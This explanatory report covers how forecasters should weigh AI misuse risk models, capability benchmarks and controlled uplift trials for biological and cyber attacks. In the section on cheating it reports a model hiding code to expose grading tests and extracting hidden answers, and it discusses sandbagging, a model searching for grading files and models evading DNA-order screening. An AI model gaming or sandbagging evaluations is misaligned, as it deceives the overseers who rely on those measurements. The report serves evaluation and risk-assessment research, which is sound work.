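The hand calculation agrees with the published 0.15% partly by luck. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing every quantity at random from its range, and reported the median. Other outputs don't match as well. The table gives 97,500 capable people instead of 89,000, and 0.153% of 2.5 million is about 3,800 deaths a year, whereas his simulated median is 2,000.

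Rounding is one reason. With 16% for spread instead of 20%, the hand calculation gives 0.12%. Another is that some of the central figures are above the medians of their ranges. Righetti assumes a lognormal distribution for deaths, which has a long upper tail. If 100,000 and 10 million are its 5th and 95th percentiles, the median is 1 million, and only the mean is near 2.5 million. A third effect works in the opposite direction. The median of a sum of skewed quantities, here the three groups, is usually higher than the sum of their medians. These errors happen to nearly cancel for the probability of an epidemic.

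A forecaster who fully accepts Righetti's model and has to state one probability should use its mean rather than its median. Someone who thinks the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, for example, should bet as though it were 1%, the average of the two. Righetti's figure of 0.15% is a median, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 0.35%, more than twice as high.

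### What changes when AI crosses a threshold

Righetti names in advance two test results that would change his inputs. The first is a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of graduates to produce an influenza virus within three months. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later roughly tested this threshold. The second is a study in which graduates with AI write an attack plan in two weeks that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

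If AI crosses both and nobody adds safeguards, Righetti's simulated probability rises to 1.0% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. Only part of the rise comes from the quantity the laboratory trial would measure. The next table shows the hand calculation with his changes made one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Graduates' technical ability rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
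| PhDs' technical ability rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates double for graduates and everyone else | 1.13% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase if it is applied first, though its share would change with the order because the effects multiply. The rest comes from assuming that such a capable system would also help experts and laypeople, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Those assumptions are plausible, but a forecaster who moves to 1.0% on the trial result alone has accepted all of them.

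The planning threshold does not change any numbers in the model because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. He reasons that AI would improve everyone's planning, but that the newly able graduates would be less exceptional than the few who could succeed today.

In the table, each extra percentage point of graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability. If a trial found a gain of two points instead of ten, and nothing else changed, the forecast would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%.

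Larger changes in expected harm require changes to several inputs at once. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' technical ability to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate to one per million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

Expected deaths can also rise much faster than the probability of an epidemic. In a further scenario, AI or another tool helps identify more dangerous viruses as well, so Righetti raises the chance of spread to 30% and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. Such a finding should barely change a forecast of whether an epidemic happens, but it should strongly influence a government's decision about how much to spend on vaccines.

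Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year for the baseline (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with both thresholds crossed (0.1% to 3.3%). GovAI's web summary of Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own estimates, but in the full report they are the reviewers'. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti's estimates is only partly reassuring, because they had read a draft with his numbers and reasoning before they answered. Even so, their answers varied so much that some of their 90% intervals did not overlap.

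### Why a strong result can move the forecast only a little

The 1.0% applies to a world in which AI gives large uplift. A forecaster who is unsure of that has to average over both possibilities, as in the earlier example that converted a belief in uplift into an attack forecast. The formula is the law of total probability:

forecast = P(large uplift) × risk with large uplift + P(no large uplift) × risk without it

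Suppose the risk is 1.0% a year with large uplift and 0.2% otherwise. The 0.2% is slightly above Righetti's baseline to allow for some smaller benefit from AI. A forecaster who gives large uplift a 30% chance should forecast 0.3 × 1.0% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 0.44%. If a well-run trial then finds little benefit and the forecaster halves the chance of large uplift to 15%, the new forecast is 0.15 × 1.0% + 0.85 × 0.2%, or 0.32%, which is only 27% lower.

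That is because much of the original 0.44% had nothing to do with large uplift. Even a trial that ruled out large uplift would leave the forecast at 0.2%, and proof of large uplift would raise it to 1.0%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is very strong evidence by the standards of this field, would raise the belief in large uplift from 30% to 81% and the forecast to 0.85%, slightly less than double the original. Evidence can move the forecast outside the range from 0.2% to 1.0% only by changing one of the two conditional risks, for instance by showing that far more people are attempting misuse than previously thought.

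A small revision after an impressive test therefore doesn't show that the forecaster is ignoring evidence, though it can be a sign of a badly chosen model. If the true risk with large uplift were 10% instead of 1.0%, the same trial would cut the forecast by nearly half, from 3.1% to 1.7%. A forecaster should write down both conditional risks before seeing the result, so that others can check whether the size of the revision follows from them.

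### A model of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to provide real data for a baseline, which the epidemic model lacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state's best hackers, with ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure in between. For each scenario, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

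The baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. Murray and colleagues estimated it from incident data, case studies and expert review. They split the probability of a successful attack into the steps of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. They assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step, so small improvements compound. For example, a hypothetical three-step attack with chances of 50%, 40% and 50% succeeds 10% of the time. If AI adds ten percentage points to each step, the attack succeeds 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6).

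The model uses two benchmarks to connect these factors to test results. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked estimators what each factor would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given level.

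The human estimators were nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached. They answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

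The factors go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each quantity to the ones it depends on. A user sets the benchmark scores, and the program samples the factors that depend on them thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. All the factors in each sample come from the same estimator, so a pessimist's guesses stay together and disagreement between estimators widens the final distribution.

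Estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of October 2025, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. Damage was higher still with an AI system able to solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. They caution that the results are illustrative and not a forecast of real risk.

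The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show why that caution is necessary. Estimated damage fell in both, partly because the AI estimator predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. They calculate the mean as the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, divided by six. Suppose the most likely baseline damage from an attack is $1 million, with a range of zero to $20 million. The mean is $4 million. If an estimator raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million to account for AI, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the mean drops to about $1.2 million. The calculation then shows AI reducing mean damage by about 70%, even though the estimator predicted that AI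 would make a typical attack more damaging.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Murray and colleagues found that the four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty about total damage in the cyber results. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts were least sure about powerful systems, for which forecasters most need the model.

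The results also depended heavily on whether human experts or an AI made the estimates. In the one scenario that both covered, the AI estimator's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When these were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Since eight scenarios rely on the AI estimator alone, Murray and colleagues think their totals may be systematically too low.

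Both groups' answers depend on a link that nobody has measured between a score on Cybench and the number of companies that criminals successfully extort. The baseline is also less reliable than the volume of cybercrime suggests, because victims hide attacks and attackers rarely publicise their failures. Rare, very costly attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and experts find these hard to include when they estimate an average.

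The risk model has no detailed account of how defenders would respond, and it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities. Both choices raise its estimate of risk. Murray and colleagues defend the assumption of full access on the grounds that users can still easily get round safeguards, and they suggest multiplying the estimate by a probability of access once safeguards improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies the same general method to cyber and biological misuse, makes expected harm depend on how a developer releases an AI model as well as on what that model can do. That is closer to what a forecaster needs, because the same test score implies different risks for an open-weight model and for one behind filters.

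### The charge of false precision

Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses does not produce a measurement. Righetti's range for the graduates' attempt rate runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100, and simulation does not narrow it. A reader who sees "0.15%" in a summary may nevertheless assume that the figure was measured. A few more years without an attack will not correct it either. Specialists have long argued over whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism at all. Righetti mentions that Bunn and Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions.

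Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, while verbal judgements do not. In the epidemic model, for example, the median expert reviewer thought that 350,000 people would be able to carry out an attack with both thresholds crossed, while Righetti thought 981,000. On the attempt rate, the median superforecaster's range for graduates was about three times higher than his. Two people who both called the risk "low but growing" could hold these opposing views without noticing, and they would still be guessing at the same quantities without stating them.

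This reply seems right about the structure of the models, but it doesn't justify confidence in their totals. The ratio between two scenarios is usually more reliable than either total, because many of the same uncertain inputs appear in both. If Righetti has set every attempt rate ten times too high, correcting the error cuts both of his probabilities tenfold, and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. A forecaster whose baseline is 0.05% could apply the same multiplier and get 0.35%. The ratio still depends on some guesses. If PhDs attempt attacks ten times as often as he thinks and his other attempt rates are right, the baseline is much higher, AI adds proportionally less, and the multiplier in the hand calculation drops to 2.7.

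Publishing the numbers also does not expose errors that everyone shares. All the reviewers of the epidemic model worked with the same six factors, so if those factors leave out a route to an epidemic, every reviewer's answer would leave it out too. A forecaster who uses either model should give its result to one significant figure, with the interval, and state which input affects the result most. A laboratory trial could then narrow a disagreement between two forecasters about technical ability, but not one about the attempt rate.

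## Capability tests and the quality of elicitation

A risk model requires an estimate of what an AI system can do, and most published evidence for that estimate comes from tests of the system alone. Some tests are sets of written questions. Others are agent tasks, in which the system works through a problem with software tools. Still others have the system try to take over a simulated computer network. Testers can repeat these tests on every new system, but repeating a laboratory trial that often would be far too slow and expensive. For each result, a forecaster has to consider whether the system could have passed without the dangerous ability or failed despite having it.

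### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test that the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the work, explains that 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. Many questions include images, and many come from problems the virologists had faced in their own experiments. The question writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

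The comparison with experts was demanding because each expert answered questions from their own subfield, excluding any they had written or reviewed. GPT-4o still outperformed 53% of them, o1 89% and o3 95% (Bengio and colleagues give 94%).

These percentages are ranks among experts, not shares of correct answers, which are much lower. SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the new version. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With ten statements, a random guess succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so a score of 50% is impressive.

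AI Frontiers concludes that public models with these skills raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people could now have skills that only a few hundred virologists had before. This assumes that a person with the model is as capable as the model, which a test without human participants cannot show. Even if that is true, the conclusion looks too strong. Suppose everyone in Righetti's model had the 20% technical ability that he gives to biology PhDs, and nothing else changed. The yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 2.8%. This 18-fold increase would be alarming, but "orders of magnitude" implies at least a 100-fold increase, which would also require many more people to attempt an attack.

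### When every new model passes

The Beam report compares 13 open-weight models. On the text-only virology questions, the best three scored 56.4%, 55.5% and 52%, more than double the experts' score. On a related test about pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models beat the experts' score of 31%, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. Testers call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the models they care about. News that a fourteenth model had also beaten the experts would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

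The scores are still far below 100%, so in principle exact scores could separate models even though the pass mark cannot, but in practice they do so only roughly. With 107 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, and the first and third models on the virology test were 4.4 points apart. On the sister test, the first and fifth models were one point apart.

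Once a test is saturated, another pass adds no information about ability. A forecaster who raised a forecast when o3 passed in 2025 should keep it raised, but should not raise it again for each later model that passes. The new results do show a change in access, because all 13 models are open-weight and people can now get this level of written knowledge without enforceable safeguards. That change belongs in a different part of the risk model from a change in ability.

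A perfect score may also mean that the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned about this possibility, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The results on the new set are much better evidence than the perfect score, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

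Tests with graded difficulty last longer. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set both models challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A forecaster can see that Astra is better but still has limits. The difficulty grades need some caution, because Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The graders' ratings evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for the model. The row of zeros cannot show which model is closer to solving an elite challenge, just as a row of perfect scores could not show which model is more capable.

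### The chance that a test finds an ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, training and computing budget. For a forecaster, its quality is the chance that the test finds a dangerous ability if the model has it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test raises a false alarm for 10% of models that lack it. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the ability and 700 would not. A test that detects the ability 60% of the time would miss 120 of the 300 and correctly clear 630 of the 700. Of the 750 models with a clean result, 120, or 16%, would have the ability. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, it would miss only 30, and the share would fall to 30 out of 660, or about 4.5%.

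| Chance that the test finds the ability | Belief after a clean result | Belief after an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 60% | 16% | 72% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 79% |

After a clean result, the estimated probability that the model has the capability is more than two thirds lower with a good test than with a mediocre one. After an alarming result, it is nearly the same with either test. A forecaster can therefore take an alarming result from a hasty team fairly seriously, provided false alarms are rare, but should know a great deal about how the testing was done before relying on a reassuring result.

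Test reports don't normally state this chance, so the forecaster has to estimate it. Someone who can't decide between 60% and 90% can use the average, 75%, which gives a belief of about 11% after a clean result. Testers could estimate the chance better by training a model to hide a known ability and then seeing how often colleagues who don't know how it was hidden can recover it.

Repeating a test adds little evidence if the second test is likely to miss the ability for the same reason as the first. If two independent tests each had a 60% chance of finding the ability, a second clean result would lower the estimated probability that the model has it from 16% to about 8%. But if the first test missed the ability because the model had no internet access, a second test without internet access would probably miss it too, and the estimate should stay close to 16%.

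### What to check in a test report

The computing budget is usually the easiest thing to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures progress in hacking with a set of short, self-contained tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text models read and write). The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. In tests on a simulated network, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving when the budget ran out.

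An attacker's budget may be larger than the testers'. In AISI's hardest simulation so far, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The attacker described in Magic's safety policy has $1 million of computing, enough for nearly 6,000 such runs. A model's failure within 2.5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about what that attacker could achieve with it.

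The number of attempts can change a result just as much. In one agent task in the Beam report, models had three attempts to divide each of ten DNA sequences into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. Beam succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%. The figure falls to 77% if the two attempts that ran out of time count as failures, and rises to 100% if one success in three attempts is enough for each sequence. In a related task, models tried to get sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Beam averaged 27.9%, but scored 51.6% when only its best attempt at each sequence counted, which moved it from eleventh place to fifth.

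The score from the best attempt is the right figure for an attacker who can tell which attempt is best. A programmer can run three versions of an attack on their own machine and keep the one that works. A beginner with three DNA designs and nobody to grade them may well pick a bad one, so the average score is closer to what they would get. Against a live network, the first attempt matters most, since a failure may alert the defenders.

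Tools and the testers' skill are harder to judge from outside. AISI gave models only a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, and says a better one would raise the scores. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had built a far more elaborate one. Small errors by testers can also lower scores. The instructions for the virology test used a dollar sign to mark the blank for the answer, and some models copied the dollar sign. If the Beam team had not noticed and corrected for this, the scoring software would have treated those answers as missing, and the lower scores would have made the models look safer.

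Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. The Beam team did not count refusals separately on the virology test, so a model that knew the answer but declined to give it was marked wrong. On a test of advanced biology where the team did count them, excluding refusals raised Beam's score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. The difference would be large for a model that refused half the questions. Readers can better judge what a model can do if testers state that they used a version without safeguards, as AISI did in its largest cyber tests.

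With open-weight models, the forecaster should also check whether testers trained the model further, because an attacker can. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned them for the tests. When a test finds no dangerous capability in an untuned open-weight model, the forecaster should therefore assume a lower chance that the test would have detected one than for a closed model with the same result.

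Finally, developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported. A later version of the same model finished it in six of ten runs and was also the first to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten runs. A forecaster who relied on the first result would have had an outdated figure for the later version.

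Ten runs are too few to show that the model's success rate doubled. If both versions had the same 45% chance of finishing, the newer one would still finish at least three more runs than the older one about 13% of the time. AISI's counts for GPT-5.5 on the same simulation also differ, with two of ten in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and three of ten in AISI's later post. The industrial simulation is further reason to think the newer Mythos really was better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

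### Cheating and holding back

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Here, a time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

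| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. If a forecaster had decided in advance to raise a forecast once a model passed 24 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether they did so. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This means it relied on its prior, which seems reasonable when a test fails in this way.

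METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast about software work, because a programmer who steals the answer has not done the job. The rule is less clearly right for a forecast about hacking, because breaking into the grading system is itself a kind of hacking, and a forecaster who treats it only as a failure throws away evidence. The forecaster can count the cheating as evidence that the model finds and exploits weaknesses, but should not count it as evidence that the model can do 270 hours of engineering.

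Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, makes it look less capable. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the dangerous ability would sandbag and escape detection. The chance of detection falls from 90% to 81%, and the probability that the model has the ability after a clean result rises from 4.5% to about 8%. Even a fairly small suspicion of sandbagging therefore nearly doubles the remaining risk when the test is otherwise good. It matters much less with the mediocre test, which often misses the ability even without sandbagging.

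Models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, but these signs do not prove that the models held back. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. On the DNA design task, Beam searched its workspace for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, and found none. Both models seem to have been trying to raise their scores. Still, a model that can recognise a test could deliberately underperform on it.

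Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI let METR do for Sol. They can also compare the model's results on a dangerous task with those on a harmless task of similar difficulty, or train it briefly on the task and see whether the score jumps. If a report mentions none of these checks, readers can't tell from it whether the model was sandbagging. METR adds that if future models show much less visible misbehavior, they might be better behaved or they might have learned to avoid detection.

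METR published under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. The approval requirement matters to a forecaster mainly because it might affect which results are published.

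### A trend that kept speeding up

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

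The revision most affects when a forecaster expects models to reach a threshold. Suppose an attack would require a model with eight times today's horizon, which is three doublings. That would take 24 months at eight months per doubling, but only about 14 at 4.7 months per doubling. In a two-year forecast, the faster rate means the capable model would exist for about the last ten months instead of arriving only at the end.

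The trend is poorly supported at its upper end. AISI had only six tasks that would take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. It had timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks and estimated the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. The tests were therefore saturated, and could show that both models were ahead of the trend but not by how much. The estimate of 4.7 months for the earlier period is more robust, since leaving out any single model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

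### From a test network to a real company

AISI had started building simulated networks because hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly. The first networks still had no defenders. After the April result, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it network access.

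On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

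Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The people who built the test were wrong about how long it would last, so other forecasters should be less confident in their own dates. Zero Energy was also close to saturated the first time AISI used it. It clearly separates Astra from Sol, but if the next model also solves it every time, the test won't show whether that model is better than Astra.

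According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' general ability, since better software, a larger budget or a human partner might improve the result. But it is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because several features of the test made the attack easier. No security staff were watching, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside.

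Real networks can also be easier targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

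A forecaster can handle this by changing only the probability of the step that the test measured. Suppose an attack on a well-defended company requires the attacker to get in, take over the internal network and avoid the security team, with chances of 30%, 20% and 30%. The attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. If the forecaster raises the middle figure to 90% because of Zero Energy, success rises to 8.1%, which is 4.5 times as high but far below the 100% in the headlines. The same model would probably be somewhat better at the other two steps too, but Zero Energy did not test them, so any increase there needs its own justification.

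These figures also assume that the attacker can use the model without safeguards, as AISI did. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to six months. The assumption may therefore hold for some attackers by then, even if every closed model remains well protected.

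## Controlled trials of people working with AI

A controlled trial can measure uplift directly, which a test of the model alone cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the two groups. Random assignment should keep differences in talent or motivation between the groups small. Most such trials on biological risk have used written work. The largest in a real laboratory, by Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site, is the best evidence so far of what beginners with AI can do in a lab.

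### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Between late June and late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had already received four hours of training in how to use AI. Neither group could ask other people for help, even on internet forums.

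The participants attempted five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

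| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The paper does not list all of these percentages, so some are calculated from the differences and ratios it reports. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the result for growing cells came close to statistical significance. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

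Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who gave up, and giving up may depend on how much help someone gets. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes one significant result less surprising.

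Many people who never finished a task still completed part of it. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after liquid measurement into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17 steps, and 17 matches the number of steps in the three core tasks. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can appear again at every later step. A statistical model of how far each person got gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

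### What nine successes can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial finds a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI, which would nearly triple the odds of completion (from 0.23 to 0.68). With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

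But the core tasks proved much harder than the team and the forecasters it consulted had expected. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so a doubling of the odds would mean about nine or ten successes among 77 people instead of five, a difference that random variation can easily obscure. The researchers calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling.

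A forecaster can convert these figures into likelihood ratios. If AI had no effect, the probability of a result of "no significant difference" would have been at least 95%. If AI doubled the odds, it would have been 64%. The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect over a doubling is therefore 95/64, or about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. Against a tripling, the ratio is 95/27, or about 3.5. With the planned 90% power, the ratio would have been 9.5.

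The counts are more informative than "no significant difference". Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If the groups were equal in size and AI made no difference, each success was equally likely to come from either group. There are 126 ways to choose four people out of nine, so the chance of exactly four successes in the AI group is 126/512, or 24.6%. If AI doubled the chance of success, each success had a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four is 126 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 10.2%. The ratio of these two chances is a likelihood ratio of 2.4 in favour of no effect over a doubling.

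The next table repeats the calculation with the true group sizes, using odds instead of probabilities. These ratios were newly calculated from the published counts and are not figures from the paper.

| Possible effect of AI on the odds of success | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| Doubles them | 2.4 |
| Triples them | 6.1 |
| Multiplies them by five | 29 |

Suppose that before the trial a forecaster gave a 40% chance to no effect, 30% to a doubling, 20% to a tripling and 10% to a fivefold increase. After the trial, these probabilities become about 71%, 22%, 6% and less than 1%, so a fivefold increase is nearly ruled out but a doubling is still plausible.

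The same trial also contains evidence in the other direction. 53 people succeeded at growing cells with AI, and 42 did without it. A similar calculation for this task favours a doubling of the odds over no effect by about 4 to 1. The forecaster shouldn't multiply this ratio by the ones in the table, because the same people produced both results and growing cells is one of the core tasks.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The model produced the estimate of a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and it gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence it estimates a 1.32-fold gain, even though the AI group did slightly worse there, because it also uses data from the other tasks. The researchers added this analysis after they saw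 how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a preregistered measure.

### A tighter limit on the number of people

The trial looks more informative about how many additional people could do the work, which is the quantity used in a risk model. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on completion of the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. Righetti's threshold for large uplift, an extra 10 points, lies outside that interval. In his model, even a gain of 6.9 points would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to only about 0.37%, if nothing else changed.

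Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning for safety research. They want researchers to replace reports of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They also ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold gain. The laboratory trial makes a gain that large very unlikely for the models it used.

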